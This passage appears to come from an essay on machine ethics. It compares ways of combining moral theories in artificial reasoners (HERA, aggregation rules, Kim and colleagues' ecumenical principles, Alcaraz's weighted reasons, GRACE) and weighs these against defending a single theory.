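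Dietrich and List propose a more general format, in which a theory has two parts. One specifies which properties of the options matter in each context, and the other specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. In the cake example, the property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer. The medium piece has this property in one context but not in the other, so the same rule covers both cases. Dietrich and List show that a very large class of moral theories fits this format.

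The format also separates a theory's verdicts from its reasons, because two theories can permit the same acts on different grounds. Dreier thinks it matters little which of two such theories we choose. Dietrich and List disagree, and compare this dispute to one about science, where two theories may predict the same observations but explain them differently. Dreier's view might be enough for a robot that only has to act, but a robot that has to explain its actions to Mr Smith also has to select which reason to give.

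A theory's verdicts alone do not show which properties it relies on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the colour of the cup predicts the person's choices as well as taste does, although it is not the reason for them.

Dietrich and List's two parts correspond roughly to how HERA works. A module's formula specifies how properties matter, and the modeller supplies the properties it can use. HERA also avoids some of the objections to consequentializing, since it does not require every principle to be expressed as a ranking of outcomes. But Dietrich and List's format covers so many theories because it leaves open which properties count, and a HERA model has to list them. For Sen's dinner party, the modeller could add a variable for greed, but would have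 to rewrite its equation whenever the biggest piece was no longer available. A common format therefore lets modellers state theories side by side, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

### Who defends the rule for conflicts

If the modules recommend different actions and the machine has to act, it must do something that at least one of them does not recommend. An aggregation rule that picks the action is therefore itself a claim about what the machine ought to do.

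A small difference between rules for combining principles can have large effects. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) rank moral principles and use the highest-ranked ones that apply to filter the options. The machine then chooses the remaining option that best serves its ordinary goal. If several principles share the top rank, an option must satisfy all of them, but Baum and colleagues mention a more permissive version in which satisfying one is enough.

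Suppose the care robot ranks the utilitarian principle and double effect equally, and double effect permits refraining from lying. The strict rule then leaves the robot no option, because each principle forbids what the other permits. The permissive rule leaves both options, so the robot chooses by its ordinary goal and lies to get Mr Smith to exercise.

Someone therefore has to defend one rule against the other. A designer who is unsure could assign a credence to each and combine their results, but this requires a further rule, which needs its own defence. The same problem could recur indefinitely.

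There are several ways to stop it. Sometimes the rules agree. In the medical case, if the good is the right to life, most of the simple rules select Alpha, so the doctor hardly needs to know which rule is correct. If the good is helpfulness, however, the rules select different treatments.

Another answer is that an aggregation rule is a principle of rationality, not of ethics. On this view, expected choiceworthiness doesn't compete with Kant's or Bentham's theory, because it only specifies what is reasonable for people who are unsure which theory is right. This may stop the regress, but the rule still needs a defence. A Kantian who thinks that nobody may trade away an absolute duty will reject a rule that allows the trade, even if it is classed as a principle of rationality.

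A third possibility is to let an institution decide. Misselhorn argues in *Artificial Moral Agents* that where machines affect the wider population, as with autonomous driving, establishing democratically legitimate laws for their design is a political task. A parliament can adopt a rule without proving that it is correct, and people who voted against it may still accept the procedure. Preferring democratic procedures is itself a moral position, but it may have more support than any particular aggregation rule.

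The regress also arises for programs with a single theory, since their designer can be asked to justify choosing it. It counts against the claim that combining theories is neutral, but it doesn't show that machines should never combine them.

### Advising people and acting alone

How much these problems matter depends on what the program is for. Misselhorn mentions MedEthEx, a learning program for medical ethics that has little or no autonomy. A multi-theory reasoner used for teaching is similar in this respect. Students can see that the doctrine of double effect forbids the lie, change the model, add a principle and decide for themselves what to believe. Nobody has to combine the verdicts, and students can learn from the disagreement between the modules.

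A system that applies several theories can give advice without choosing one, as long as a person makes the decision and has time to question the advice. The selection of theories can still influence that person. A hospital committee that sees seven verdicts for a treatment and one against may treat them as votes, even if several of the seven come from modules that use variants of one theory. Designers can reduce this risk by grouping related modules and showing the model's assumptions next to the verdicts.

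A machine that acts alone cannot leave the choice between theories open. One of Misselhorn's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. It can vacuum up the insect, drive around it or chase it away. If nobody is at home to ask, someone must have decided beforehand whether a ladybird's life counts. In Rautenbach and Keet's versions of the theories, animals count under divine command theory but not under Kantianism. Stopping to wait for instructions is also a choice, because it spares the ladybird and leaves the floor dirty.

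A robot could act only when its modules agree and otherwise ask a person. This is sensible when waiting does little harm, such as when a care robot is unsure whether to tell relatives that a patient has skipped breakfast. In the trolley case, five people die if the robot waits for an answer, just as they do if it decides not to act. The owner could instead choose the settings in advance, as in Genet, but those settings also affect people who never agreed to them.

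Misselhorn concludes that recommending one approach for all machines makes little sense, because the right one depends on a system's purpose and context. An autonomous vehicle may need a different design from a domestic care robot, whose user could reasonably decide how often it reminds them to drink.

### Principles that bind together

Several research groups accept that they cannot avoid some ethical commitment and try to choose one that people with different theories could share. Kim and colleagues call their framework "ecumenical" and require an action to satisfy all three of its principles.

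- **Generalization.** The agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because they can get away with it fails this test, because shops would improve their security if everyone did so.
- **Autonomy.** The agent must not act in a way that it has to believe is incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.
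- **Utility.** The agent must be able to rationally believe that no other ethical action available would produce more utility.

Kim and colleagues derive the principles from one idea, that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that those reasons justify it for everybody. The facts come from observation. For example, researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

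The framework needs no rule for weighing utility against its other two principles, because the utility principle compares only actions that have already passed them. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is unlikely. Not braking fails because it is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans. The driver must therefore brake, and the number of people at risk does not affect the decision. By the same reasoning, the driver would have to brake even if the vehicle behind were a bus with fifty passengers.

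The trolley case is harder. Throwing the switch is incompatible with the plans of the person on the sidetrack. But if failing to brake violates the pedestrian's autonomy, then not throwing the switch seems to violate the autonomy of the five people on the main track. Both options then fail, which leaves no ethical actions to compare using the utility principle.

The framework also treats utilitarianism as one requirement among three, which many utilitarians would reject, and derives it from a deontological account of action. Kim and colleagues don't defend the three principles in detail or claim that the set is complete. A framework that combines theories in this way is best understood as a new theory that draws on older ones. It may attract broad support, but adopting it still means choosing a theory.

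### Weighing reasons

Alcaraz and colleagues try to do without an ethical theory by starting from reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action and have different weights. An action is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh those against it. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. On this account, ethical theories disagree mainly about which facts are reasons.

In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is looking at it. Your promise and your own enjoyment each have a weight of 2 in favor of eating the cake. Your niece's hunger (3) and enjoyment (2) count in favor of giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (3). Adding the weights gives 4 for eating the cake and 2 for giving it away.

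Alcaraz and colleagues chose these weights themselves, but they propose learning weights from cases with known right answers. They tested this on artificial cases, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters sets of weights and keeps the most successful. After training on 200 cases with 50 considerations, it predicted about 90 per cent of new verdicts correctly. It did about as well when 40 per cent of the training cases were likely to have random answers.

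Part of the explanation is that the weights matter less than one might expect. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, 62 to 73 per cent of the verdicts were still correct, largely because the structure of the case already specified what counts as a reason for what. In a real application, experts might have to provide this structure and judge the training cases. They would not need to name a theory, but their moral views would influence both. The experiments also test only whether the algorithm can recover verdicts that a formula generated, so they provide no evidence about real moral disagreements.

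*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) also builds on reasons. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit rules to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A separate decision module picks the action that best serves the system's ordinary goal, and a guard blocks anything impermissible. A "moral advisor" corrects mistakes case by case and gives a reason each time. This advisor could be a user, a committee of experts or the result of a public process.

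The paper illustrates this with an AI therapist that starts with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The rule prevents the system from reporting the patient's location, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a rule requiring such reports, which takes priority over the privacy rule.

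Then the patient asks the system not to intervene. The system also has a rule to follow patients' express wishes, and nothing ranks this rule against the duty to report. The moral module therefore treats both options as permissible and leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the decision module, which is designed to pursue the system's ordinary goals. That module may consider how serious the risk is or what serves the therapy.

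Jahn and colleagues say that reasons do not require commitment to a unique "ethical ground truth". The format does not require it, but GRACE's advisor ultimately decides which reasons count and how they rank. GRACE's advantage is that each correction comes with a reason that others can examine and dispute, so the system's moral position can develop without anyone stating it in full at the start.

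### Defending a single theory

The remaining alternative is to argue for one theory and build a reasoner that uses it. Supporters of this approach can say that disagreement is a reason to look for the best theory, and that placing several side by side improves none of them. In *Précis*, Portmore describes giving up utilitarianism because its demands for unreasonable sacrifices conflict with another view he finds attractive, that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires. He went on to defend a different form of consequentialism. A table of verdicts could have shown him that utilitarianism disagrees with other theories, but he needed an argument to decide which view to give up.

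If a machine uses a single theory, its designer does not have to choose a list of theories or a rule for resolving conflicts between them. People who object to the machine's decisions also know which theory to criticise. The designer still has to select a version of the theory and write the model, so the problems of modelling harm, intention and cause remain. And if the theory is wrong about a case, the program has no other module that could alert the user by producing a conflicting verdict.
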